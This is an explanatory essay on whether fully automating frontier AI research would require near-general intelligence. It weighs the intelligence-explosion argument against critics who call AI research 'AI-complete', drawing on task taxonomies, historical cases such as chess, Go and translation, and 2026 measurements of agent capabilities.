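# Whether automating AI research requires near-general intelligence

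## The argument that automating AI research is enough, and what that research consists of

AI research is the work of making AI models more capable. It includes programming and running computers as well as the science, and many writers call all of it "AI R&D". The few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They already use their own models for much of this work and aim to automate more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, says this trend could end with an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

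In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine would design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine could design machines because it was already general. The newer one-threshold argument reverses this order. It holds that AI need only learn to do AI research, and that the automated researchers will then build whatever comes next. People use this argument to defend short timelines, meaning early dates for AI that transforms the economy and society.

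### The argument in steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known wording in 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, develops the argument more carefully, with an economic model. Their combined reasoning is roughly as follows.

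1. Before long, AI systems will be able to do all the work of AI research, whether or not they can also control robots or run a biology laboratory.
2. The developer of such a system can run a very large number of copies of it.
3. Those copies will improve AI software much faster than people do now, even on the chips that the developer already has.
4. The improved systems will take over the research and improve the software again, and these gains will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.
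5. So AI far more capable than people, across most fields, will arrive soon after AI takes over AI research.

For step 1, Eth and Davidson require full automation, meaning a system that can replace any remote research worker at a company that advances the state of the art. Aschenbrenner also has full automation in mind, but he considers the job "fairly straightforward": read the literature and come up with questions, write experiments to test them, interpret the results, and repeat. He expects AI to match the best people at this by the end of 2027.

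Step 2 is a calculation of how many AI researchers the chips could run. Aschenbrenner estimates perhaps 100 million human-researcher equivalents, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously estimates that one developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the frontier companies employ.

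In step 3, "software" means everything in AI except the hardware: the structure of the model, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary program around a model that lets it use tools. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. He argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of such gains, a factor of 100,000, into a year or less. In this estimate, a million times more labour speeds up progress only tenfold, because testing ideas uses experiment compute, the computing power that a laboratory sets aside for trying things out. Aschenbrenner regards the need for experiment compute as the most important constraint on the process.

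Step 4 needs more explanation. When an improvement halves the computation a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The next halving is harder to find, because the easier improvements have already been made. Progress accelerates if the doubled workforce finds it in less time than the last one took, and slows if it needs longer. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They add that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

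Step 1 leaves out robotics and the other sciences, which become problems for the new systems to solve in step 5. A forecaster who accepts steps 2 to 5 therefore only needs to estimate when step 1 will happen.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and allows a couple of years for it. Critics of the argument give that tenth far more weight. They argue that frontier AI research is "AI-complete", meaning that it draws on so much judgment, unwritten know-how, coordination and open-ended exploration that a system able to do all of it would already be close to general intelligence. If they are right, Step 1 would not be a shortcut, because reaching it would mean solving most of the problem that the automated researchers were supposed to solve afterwards.

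Aschenbrenner's chapter starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), as its title indicates, and describes the automated researchers as AGIs. But his sentence about needing "just AI research" sets a lower requirement.

### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

How much step 1 demands depends on what AI research involves. A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers and a recipe for turning an input into an output. Training adjusts the numbers, and a training run is one continuous stretch of training. The first and best-known stage is pretraining, in which the network works through an enormous body of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right tokens more likely. The resulting network is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

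Later stages, together called post-training, shape it into one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. Chan and colleagues note that much of the recent progress in both fields has come from models that learn from their own checked attempts. This training also helps produce agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, opening files, running code, reading the output and trying again.

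A large training run can take three months or more, so researchers don't use one to test a raw idea. They train small models first and use scaling laws, regular curves that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, to predict results at full size. These first experiments can be very small. *Situational Awareness* points out that the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. But larger confirming runs also use a lot of computing power, because a laboratory wants to be confident of a marginal gain before adding it to its main product.

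Throughout this work, staff evaluate models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and by looking for bugs and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the whole as a labour-intensive process in which people design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch problems in training, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the others.

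Some of this work is engineering and some is research proper. Engineering starts from a known goal, such as making code run on ten thousand chips or finding out why a job crashed. Research proper includes choosing the question, designing an experiment that would answer it, and deciding what the answer means. One person often does both in the same afternoon, and OpenAI counts the people who build its infrastructure as researchers. But the company draws a similar line between two of its milestones. Its automated "research intern", which it had by September 2026, carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 is meant to advance deep learning under human supervision.

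### More than sixty tasks

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a finer breakdown of AI research in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_. O*NET is a database that economists use to split about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but it is too coarse to describe AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

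Epoch's authors, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, built their list from the literature and from brainstorming. They split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the halves at very different times. Part of their motive was distrust of benchmarks. It is one thing, they write, to fine-tune a small old model, and another to coordinate five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which OpenAI glosses in a line each:

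- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, and where to allocate resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets, including the code for experiments.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the service that users reach. Epoch divides this into watching runs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public service stable.
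- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployment, and work from outside the company.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions, for example in a memo that summarizes what a project learned.

Build and Run are mostly engineering, Decide and Analyze are mostly research proper, and Design is a mix of both. The list divides tasks most finely where they call for "taste", because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) pick out three decisions that the list covers: which experiment to run next, whether to commit large amounts of computing power to scaling up a project, and what to ship to the mainline model. They also note that the list omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

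Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with one task, monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI contributes | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience; the work itself does not change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
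| 2, assists | A real speed-up on parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything | AI writes the script that plots the warning signs |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI diagnoses a fault and drafts a repair; the engineer chooses what to do |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, AI does so, and the engineer signs off on its interventions |
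| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The engineer works on something else |

The ratings are the authors' own impressions, which they call subjective. The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters a great deal for the one-threshold argument, because step 1 requires level 5 on every task essential to the research. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, roughly level 4, had reached 26 percent by August 2026. Nobody knows exactly which tasks are essential. Epoch AI observes that automated researchers might never need to write a summary memo if they can share findings another way, and that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like how researchers work today.

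### One improvement, from idea to release

Suppose a researcher notices, in charts from old runs, that models seem to learn more from mathematical text when it comes late in pretraining. The obvious improvement is to hold that text back until near the end.

Researchers have to judge whether an idea is worth testing before they write any code, because chips are scarce and their colleagues have ideas too. An intern at a frontier lab told Aschenbrenner about spending months proposing experiments to a senior researcher, who kept answering that there was no need to run them because the result was already predictable. The senior researcher's sense of what would work came from years of earlier experiments.

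Unwritten know-how first seems to matter in the design of the test. Training runs commonly end with smaller and smaller adjustments to the network, so late text affects a model differently from early text, whatever its subject. A good experiment has to separate the effect of timing from the effect of subject. Textbooks cover this problem, but others are known only to people who have run into them, and an experiment has dozens of settings to get wrong. *Situational Awareness* quotes the researcher Jason Wei on the rare people who get such settings right on the first try by intuition, and whom he considers ten to a hundred times as productive as others.

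Writing the code is the easy part to automate, because a quick test can confirm that the texts arrive in the intended order. The researcher then has to interpret results from small models of four sizes. The change helps at the two smallest sizes, helps less at the third, and at the fourth makes a difference too slight to tell from chance. The gain may fade as models grow, or the fourth run may have a bug. A larger run would help settle the question but would take chips from somebody else's project. According to Chan and colleagues, it is unsettled even in general how far small experiments can guide decisions at frontier scale, so the researcher has to make a judgment and defend it.

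If the decision is yes, the new ordering has to be coordinated with other teams, because the main model takes in changes from many of them at once. The reinforcement-learning team may be planning to add mathematics at its own stage, which would make it pointless, and the data team may have altered the mixture since the small runs finished. Someone has to find this out, often by asking, and then persuade whoever controls the schedule.

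If the error rate jumps weeks into the main training run, the staff can wait, or go back to a saved copy and skip the data that seemed to cause the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of large runs as a matter of heuristics and interventions on the fly. Post-training, evaluation and a decision about release follow. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

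The imagined change involves little novelty because it is in-paradigm research, which improves a known method without replacing it. A researcher who wanted to replace next-token prediction would have no scaling law to extend and might find that the existing benchmarks measured the wrong thing. Forethought counts new paradigms as software progress too, so automated researchers who fully replaced human ones would have to attempt this kind of work wherever people now do. Aschenbrenner stresses how simple some of the last decade's biggest breakthroughs were. Residual connections, for instance, add a layer's input back to its output, which takes a few characters of code. But people may have tried many other short changes before finding one that worked.

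## What it means for a task to need general intelligence

Critics who call AI research "AI-complete" are using a term that the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined in the 1980s. By 1991, the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, had an entry for it. According to the entry, which Yampolskiy quotes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, solving an AI-complete problem presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence", so the problem is "just too hard". Its examples were building a system that sees as well as a person and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. The glossary's editors wrote that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context these tasks seemed to require, and they repeated this in the 1996 and 2003 versions of *AI-complete*, changing only the year.

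### The analogy with NP-completeness

Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take far too long. One example is whether a van can visit forty towns within 1,000 miles, since a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly rewritten as a case of it, which is called a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete without having a fast method for solving it.

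To do the same for AI, one would have to define the class of problems and then supply the reduction. Yampolskiy attempted both in 2012. His class contains every problem that can be solved by a "human oracle", an imaginary function with every cognitive ability that any person has. The first problem he proposes as AI-complete is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. The judge may ask anything, so any problem that people can solve can become a question in the test. Chess does not qualify because a starting position holds too little information to encode such questions.

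The proof is valid for a perfect oracle, but it mostly shows that any question can be asked in a test that allows every question. It gives no reason to think that a program good at the questions judges usually ask could answer the rest. John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, had called the notion of AI-completeness worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, offered as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of formal logic is valid. No program can do that in every case. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem was therefore only "AI-hard" (at least as difficult as the AI-complete problems but outside the class), unless people can do things that no computer can.

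No fixed procedure turns a lawsuit or a medical diagnosis into an AI research problem. The critics' claim is a conjecture about abilities, and the evidence for it has to come from observing how people and machines do the work.

### Three claims under one word

Because the term is loose, people can use it for three different claims about AI research.

- The direct claim: the abilities that people use in AI research are most of the abilities that people have.
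- The indirect claim: a system that could do all of AI research could build systems for everything else.
- The timing claim: AI able to do all of AI research will arrive at about the time when AI can do most other jobs.

Older definitions already mix the direct and indirect senses. Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* calls an area AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to "producing a generally intelligent computer program". It includes language because understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, which is a direct claim about what the task contains. It also includes learning, because a developer could build a learning system and "send it to school". That claim is indirect, since the machine would start out ignorant and become generally intelligent later. Chow's *AI-completeness* (2007), from a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics,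 proposes a definition close to the indirect sense. Under this definition, a problem is AI-complete if the methods that produced a solver for it would also produce solvers for any other problem requiring intelligence, even if the original solver is useless for those problems.

The one-threshold argument depends on the indirect claim. Even if the fully automated researcher that Forethought describes knew nothing about surgery, it could build an AI that did. Yampolskiy argues similarly about programming. An assignment can ask for a program that converses like a person, so anyone who could complete every programming assignment could pass the Turing test by writing a program that passes it. A critic who calls AI research AI-complete only in this indirect sense has conceded most of step 5.

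The direct claim, which Epoch AI's researchers have defended in one form, counts against step 1. If it is true, we are unlikely to see a system that does every job at a frontier lab but cannot handle a commercial lawsuit. Such a system would already read long documents, weigh weak evidence, anticipate objections and persuade colleagues, so it would lack little except knowledge of the law. Someone who accepts only the indirect claim can think such a system quite possible and expect the gap to close soon.

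Suppose a forecaster expects that AI, at the present pace, will be able to do most desk jobs by 2040. If the forecaster accepts the one-threshold argument, they would look for an earlier date, perhaps 2032, when AI can do AI research, and expect everything else shortly afterwards. If the timing claim is right, there is no such earlier date.

The direct claim makes the timing claim more likely without guaranteeing it. Developers know their own work better than they know a lawyer's, so they might train AI to do theirs some years sooner. The timing claim could also be true without the direct one, if companies keep improving a single model for many uses and its abilities happen to mature together. All three claims could be true at once, in which case automated researchers could speed up whatever comes after general intelligence but would do little to make general intelligence arrive sooner.

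### Chess, Go, translation and conversation

People have claimed that other tasks need general intelligence, and several of those claims have since been tested by building machines to do the tasks. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone. A program that could would be one of "general intelligence", and might decline a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered this prediction thoroughly disproved even though IBM's Deep Blue had by then lost its first match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it had no idea of strategy and could not answer "What is checkmate?" It went on to beat Kasparov in 1997.

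Davis also thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won the first match by stepping outside the game to find the machine's weaknesses, and a reasoner who can do that is far more creative than one who can't. Davis may be right about reasoners, but winning at chess turned out not to require that ability. A narrow system did the same task by searching through positions faster than any person could.

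Go was the next candidate, because it has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. In ChessBase's *Forget chess*, the computer designer Danny Hillis suggests that Go might be "the fruit fly for studying intuition", as chess had been for logic. ChessBase's writers thought brute force was far more likely to succeed first. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions, which looks something like intuition. According to *Computer Go*, it beat the European champion in 2015, the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. A later version learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo was also a narrow system doing the original task.

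In 2007, when the best Go programs were still "hopelessly bad", Chow conjectured that no strategy game people can comfortably play is AI-complete. Go is a less clear case by Chow's own definition, though, because some of AlphaGo's method carried over to general-purpose models. Laboratories now train those models partly with reinforcement learning, which made AlphaGo strong.

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the example of a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers understand that "pen" means a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact, and a translator needs an unlimited number of others like it. Bar-Hillel (1962) concluded that fully automatic translation would never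 approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

Bar-Hillel was largely right about what the task needs but wrong about whether machines could acquire it. For decades, translation programs did a changed version of the task, producing rough drafts that readers had to correct or tolerate. Specialized neural networks later became good at routine text. Sentences like the one about the pen are now handled by broader systems, language models, which picked up the relevant facts while learning to predict text of every kind. Harris (2007), in *AI-completeness*, part of the same discussion as Chow, felt that offering a very large neural network as the solution to an AI-complete problem would be "like cheating".

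Conversation has also long had easier versions. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, fooled some people who did not know they might be talking to a program, which is far easier than fooling a suspicious judge. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, made the test easier by restricting the topic. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) considers that restriction insufficient and says the systems of its day were far from passing the unrestricted test. Language models can now converse about nearly any subject, so a broad system succeeded here as well.

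Chess and Go are evidence that people overestimate what a task needs, because they assume it requires the abilities they use to do it themselves. The claim that AI research requires near-general intelligence rests on similar reasoning, so it deserves some suspicion. But the systems that do language tasks well are broad. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, there are no signs that language models are developing as AlphaGo did, when training in one narrow domain produced skill far beyond any person's.

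AI research resembles both groups. Making code run faster is like a game because a program can make many attempts and measure each one. Choosing a research direction can't be scored this way, and much of the surrounding work is reading, writing and arguing in ordinary language. The AI that laboratories now use for research is mostly these same broad models. A narrow automated researcher, an AlphaGo for AI research, therefore looks unlikely. This is weaker than the direct claim, because it may only reflect how developers currently build capable systems.

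A broad system can also fall well short of a general one. Shapiro reasoned that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because language draws on knowledge of everything. Language models now have encyclopedic knowledge and fluency, but people still do much of the work in the laboratories that train them. Either Shapiro's inference was wrong, or a complete language system requires more than knowledge and fluency.

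### Degrees of generality and of automation

Near-general intelligence means the ability to do most of the cognitive work that people do, at or near a skilled person's level. "Most", "near" and "skilled" are all matters of degree. Yampolskiy describes two versions of a human oracle, one that combines the abilities of all human minds and one that gives their average answer. No individual is generally intelligent by the combined standard. An automated laboratory would fall between the two, because it would have to match excellent chip engineers and experimenters but would not need a surgeon's skills.

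The length of the work also matters. Chow pointed out that people translate a text or play a game of Go in hours, but write great novels and do first-rate mathematics over years. A system might match a laboratory's staff at everything that takes an afternoon and still fail at projects that take a year. Chow had suggested first-rate, original mathematics as an example of an AI-complete task, but AI has since solved famous open problems and still does not do every job in a laboratory. So a critic who says that AI research needs "nearly" general intelligence should specify how much of it is needed, because the shortcut saves a great deal of work if AI research needs half of what people can do but very little if it needs 95 percent.

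The term "AI-complete" concerns only full automation and leaves open how much of a task a weaker system could take over. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim, but described partly mechanized translation as "attainable in the near future". Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, included a human in the computation, which lets them classify problems by how the effort is divided between person and machine.

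Programming is the example closest to AI research. In 2012 Yampolskiy wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Most of the people Clark meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this automates "a major component" of AI research and speeds up the people who do the rest. The automation is large in scale but partial, so the remaining components could still need something close to general intelligence.

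Researchers can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* asked researchers about AI agents that could solve a set of research-engineering tests. Some described their work in ways that suggested such agents might take over half of their hours. Two others objected that research relies on harder, more open-ended tasks than those in the tests. Both could be right, since the estimate is about partial automation and the objection is mainly about full automation. One participant warned that the hours saved could badly overstate or understate the effect on progress, which depends on which tasks people still have to do and how long those take.

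## The case that full automation needs a broad set of abilities

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a form of the direct claim in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They discuss research and development (R&D) in every field, with AI research as one case among many, and argue against the expectation that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else." Their argument about abilities has four steps.

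1. Abstract reasoning is not enough for most of the tasks in a research job. Erdil and Barnett use the term for purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, and they include coding, writing reports and proving theorems.
2. The remaining tasks need agency (pursuing a goal through many actions without constant direction), coherence over long projects, an understanding of images and other material besides text, coordination with people, and often a pair of hands.
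3. An AI with all these abilities could also do most other jobs.
4. So AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully takes over research.

Step 3 is close to the direct claim. Step 4 goes further than the timing claim, since it puts the automation of most other jobs before that of research.

The article also gives a commercial reason for expecting this order. By its estimate, R&D spending has driven only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit. Developers would therefore earn more by selling AI for ordinary work. The separate argument that research needs computing power as well as labour concerns how much automated researchers would speed up progress.

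### The evidence from job descriptions

For their worked example, Erdil and Barnett took the job of medical scientist from O*NET, a database that Epoch AI later found too coarse for AI research. They listed 14 tasks with O*NET's importance scores and guessed that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six: standardizing drug dosages and manufacturing procedures. Weighting the tasks by importance makes little difference, because the six make up 43 percent of the list and 40 percent of the total weight.

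Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that someone has to do in person. They concluded that much of research consists of physical manipulation and "advanced agency".

Medical science is an awkward example for a dispute about AI research, because much of it happens at a laboratory bench. The table below pairs each of the eight tasks that failed their test with its nearest equivalent at a frontier lab.

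| Importance | Medical scientist's task | Nearest equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handling toxic materials safely | None |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and microbes | Evaluating a trained model by running tests on it |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | Planning and directing experiments |
| 87 | Preparing and analyzing tissue samples | Preparing and analyzing data |
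| 78 | Developing methods and instruments for medical use | Developing training methods and evaluations |
| 77 | Studying health and physiology | Studying how models behave |
| 73 | Investigating how diseases arise and spread | Finding out why a training run went wrong |
| 70 | Using microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment | Starting a job on a cluster of chips |

People do most of the work in the right-hand column by typing. Somebody still has to replace broken chips, but a technician can do that, and Forethought's definition of full automation covers only remote workers. The tasks that are hard in both medicine and AI research are planning studies, developing methods and tracing causes.

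O*NET also describes an occupation much closer to AI research. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* gives "Machine Learning Research Scientist" as another title for computer and information research scientists. *Computer and Information Research Scientists* is a published copy of that occupation's task list. Of its first seven core tasks, three involve dealing with people: scheduling work, consulting users and vendors about computing needs, and meeting managers and vendors to win their cooperation. Another is judging whether proposed projects are feasible, and none of the seven involves laboratory bench work.

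Erdil and Barnett's medical example is inconsistent. They name coordination with others among the critical parts of the job that go beyond reasoning, yet they marked conferring with health departments, advising physicians and teaching students as tasks that reasoning alone could handle. By the same standard, reasoning alone should also be enough for all three of the computer scientist's tasks that involve other people. A one-line description is too short to show whether it is, because "confer" could mean sending a summary or persuading a hostile committee.

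GPT-4.5 worked only from descriptions of this kind, so its labels add little. Asking it about 12 occupations covers more jobs but doesn't make any single label more reliable. The article does not compare the labels with the opinions of people who do the work. The middle group is also out of date, because AI agents now handle complex computer use every day.

### What a machine researcher could do without

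Job descriptions include some tasks that people do only because of their own limits. Laboratories hold status meetings partly because nobody has time to read everything their colleagues write. Researchers click through menus because menus suit them, but a program can often send the same command directly. An automated laboratory might drop such tasks, and Epoch AI makes this allowance for summary memos in its later list. To that extent, step 2 overstates what a machine researcher would need.

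The error can also go the other way. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* questions the common assumption that AI will have automated software engineering once it can complete large enough projects alone. A list of tasks leaves out much of the work that connects them, such as noticing in the middle of one task that another has become pointless. Most lists would also omit checking whether another team's plans have changed, as the researcher had to in the earlier example about mathematical text. An AI could be good at every listed task and still fail to check.

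*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that fully automating the field would require an AI able to take on nearly every responsibility a person can have at a computer. It defines full automation as the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip, already write nearly all machine code. Since 2000, ready-made libraries have also replaced much of what web developers used to write by hand, yet employment of software engineers has grown over the same period. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect AI to shift engineers' time towards planning, testing, coordinating teams and deciding what a program should do. Software engineering could therefore be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate but among the last that it automates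 fully.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the engineer's job is nearly automated because AI writes code. It is less convincing as an argument that the rest of the job needs every ability used in office work. The remaining responsibilities could be few and specific to software, in which case an AI might learn them without learning to do much else.

### Erdil's version for AI research

A month after the Epoch AI article, Erdil (2025) applied the argument directly to AI research in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Erdil argues that people who picture research as writing code and reasoning about results overlook how messy and full of detail real workplaces are. Erdil therefore expects that AI research will not be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

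This version no longer depends on toxic materials or microscopes, but its conclusion is narrower. Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of American wages. If AI research is as hard to automate as those jobs, a system that could do it could also do a great deal of office work. It might still be unable to do retail work, which was the March article's first example of a common job. "Most other jobs in the economy" therefore has to become something like "most jobs at a computer". This narrower claim could still undermine the one-threshold argument.

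Erdil does not support the comparison with a list of tasks in AI research, so it rests mainly on the general observation about messy workplaces. The difficulty of the researcher's job is one of the essay's three arguments against a software-only singularity, a runaway improvement in AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil calls the three arguments "not very strong", partly because nobody has settled how complex the researcher's job is.

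### Whether other jobs would go first

Even if AI research needs agency, coordination and the rest, it may need them at a different level from other jobs. An automated researcher has to settle scheduling conflicts with other teams, which takes much less social skill than calming a frightened patient or persuading a couple to buy a house. It can also be wrong more often than most workers and still be useful. If nine of its ten ideas fail in cheap experiments and the tenth works, the laboratory keeps the tenth, but an accountant who was wrong that often would soon be fired. But the researcher may need better scientific judgment than almost any other job requires. Step 3 follows only if a system good enough for AI research is good enough, ability by ability, for most other jobs.

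Moravec's paradox, which Erdil and Barnett themselves rely on, raises a further difficulty for step 4. The paradox is that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the two apply it to agency and common sense, which remain difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning. Erdil roughly estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that require agency, such as researching a question on the web.

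The paradox supports the view that research is harder to automate than its equations and code suggest. But it also weakens the inference that "more routine jobs" will be automated first, because a job that is routine for a person may be hard for a machine.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't work as a video editor. He expects AI to become good at AI research, as it has at mathematics, because the field has many proxies for success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that most of the work is in defining a measure that a system can't game. If Wu is right, the checkable part of AI research could be automated early without the rest following.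 Even so, Patel's example shows that one system can be extraordinary at very difficult intellectual work and poor at an ordinary office job, which would be less likely if step 3 were true.

Erdil and Barnett also move between two claims about the order in which jobs will be automated. They write that when AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be "feasible" to automate most other jobs, but they also expect that many of those jobs will already have been automated by then. The second claim is about how companies have used AI, which can lag behind what AI is able to do. If a single model became able to do AI research and legal work on the same day, its developer could start using it for research that afternoon, but law firms would need time to test it, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators.

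Frontier labs have other reasons to automate their own research first. They know that work best, they have years of records to train a model on, and the researchers AI would replace are expensive. They also capture more of the benefit from research than most companies do, because they sell the better models that result, although rivals eventually learn many of their methods. The commercial argument based on the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to what these companies will automate first.

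Some readers of the article also argued that research will be automated early because it is so valuable, whatever abilities it requires. Barnett replied by restating his thesis in economic terms, saying that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. That may be true, but it does not show which will happen first. Barnett also agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people across essentially all tasks, so he and these readers disagreed about the route and the timing.

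Events so far only partly fit the order the article predicted. By November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. AI had not taken over most ordinary jobs by then. This does not refute Erdil and Barnett's prediction, which concerns full automation, but they had also expected any large acceleration in science and technology to come only after AI mastered the "messy and complex demands" of real work. A doubling at one company is smaller than the acceleration they described, but it happened before AI had mastered those demands.

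Erdil now emphasizes a different disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he differs from people who expect an imminent intelligence explosion mainly in how much he believes in the software-only singularity. Someone can therefore give up much of the argument about abilities and still doubt that automated researchers would quickly bring about everything else.

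### Agency and long projects in 2026

Agency and long projects were the most plausible obstacles in the original argument, and they are where AI has changed most since. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, when Erdil and Barnett published, the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

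Results from early 2026 illustrate what such tasks involve. An earlier set of tests had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but was reliable on only four. Agents also wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected.

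These tasks take sustained work across many files and steps, so a project's length alone no longer seems to demand near-general intelligence. Erdil and colleagues had predicted something like this. They saw the narrowness of AI agents as essentially a data problem, and expected richer and more varied training environments to produce more general agency. They also warned that automatic grading is easy when code has to pass a set of tests, but much harder when a customer's instructions are vague or when the code has to be easy to maintain. The browser and the compiler have detailed specifications, so they are easy to grade automatically.

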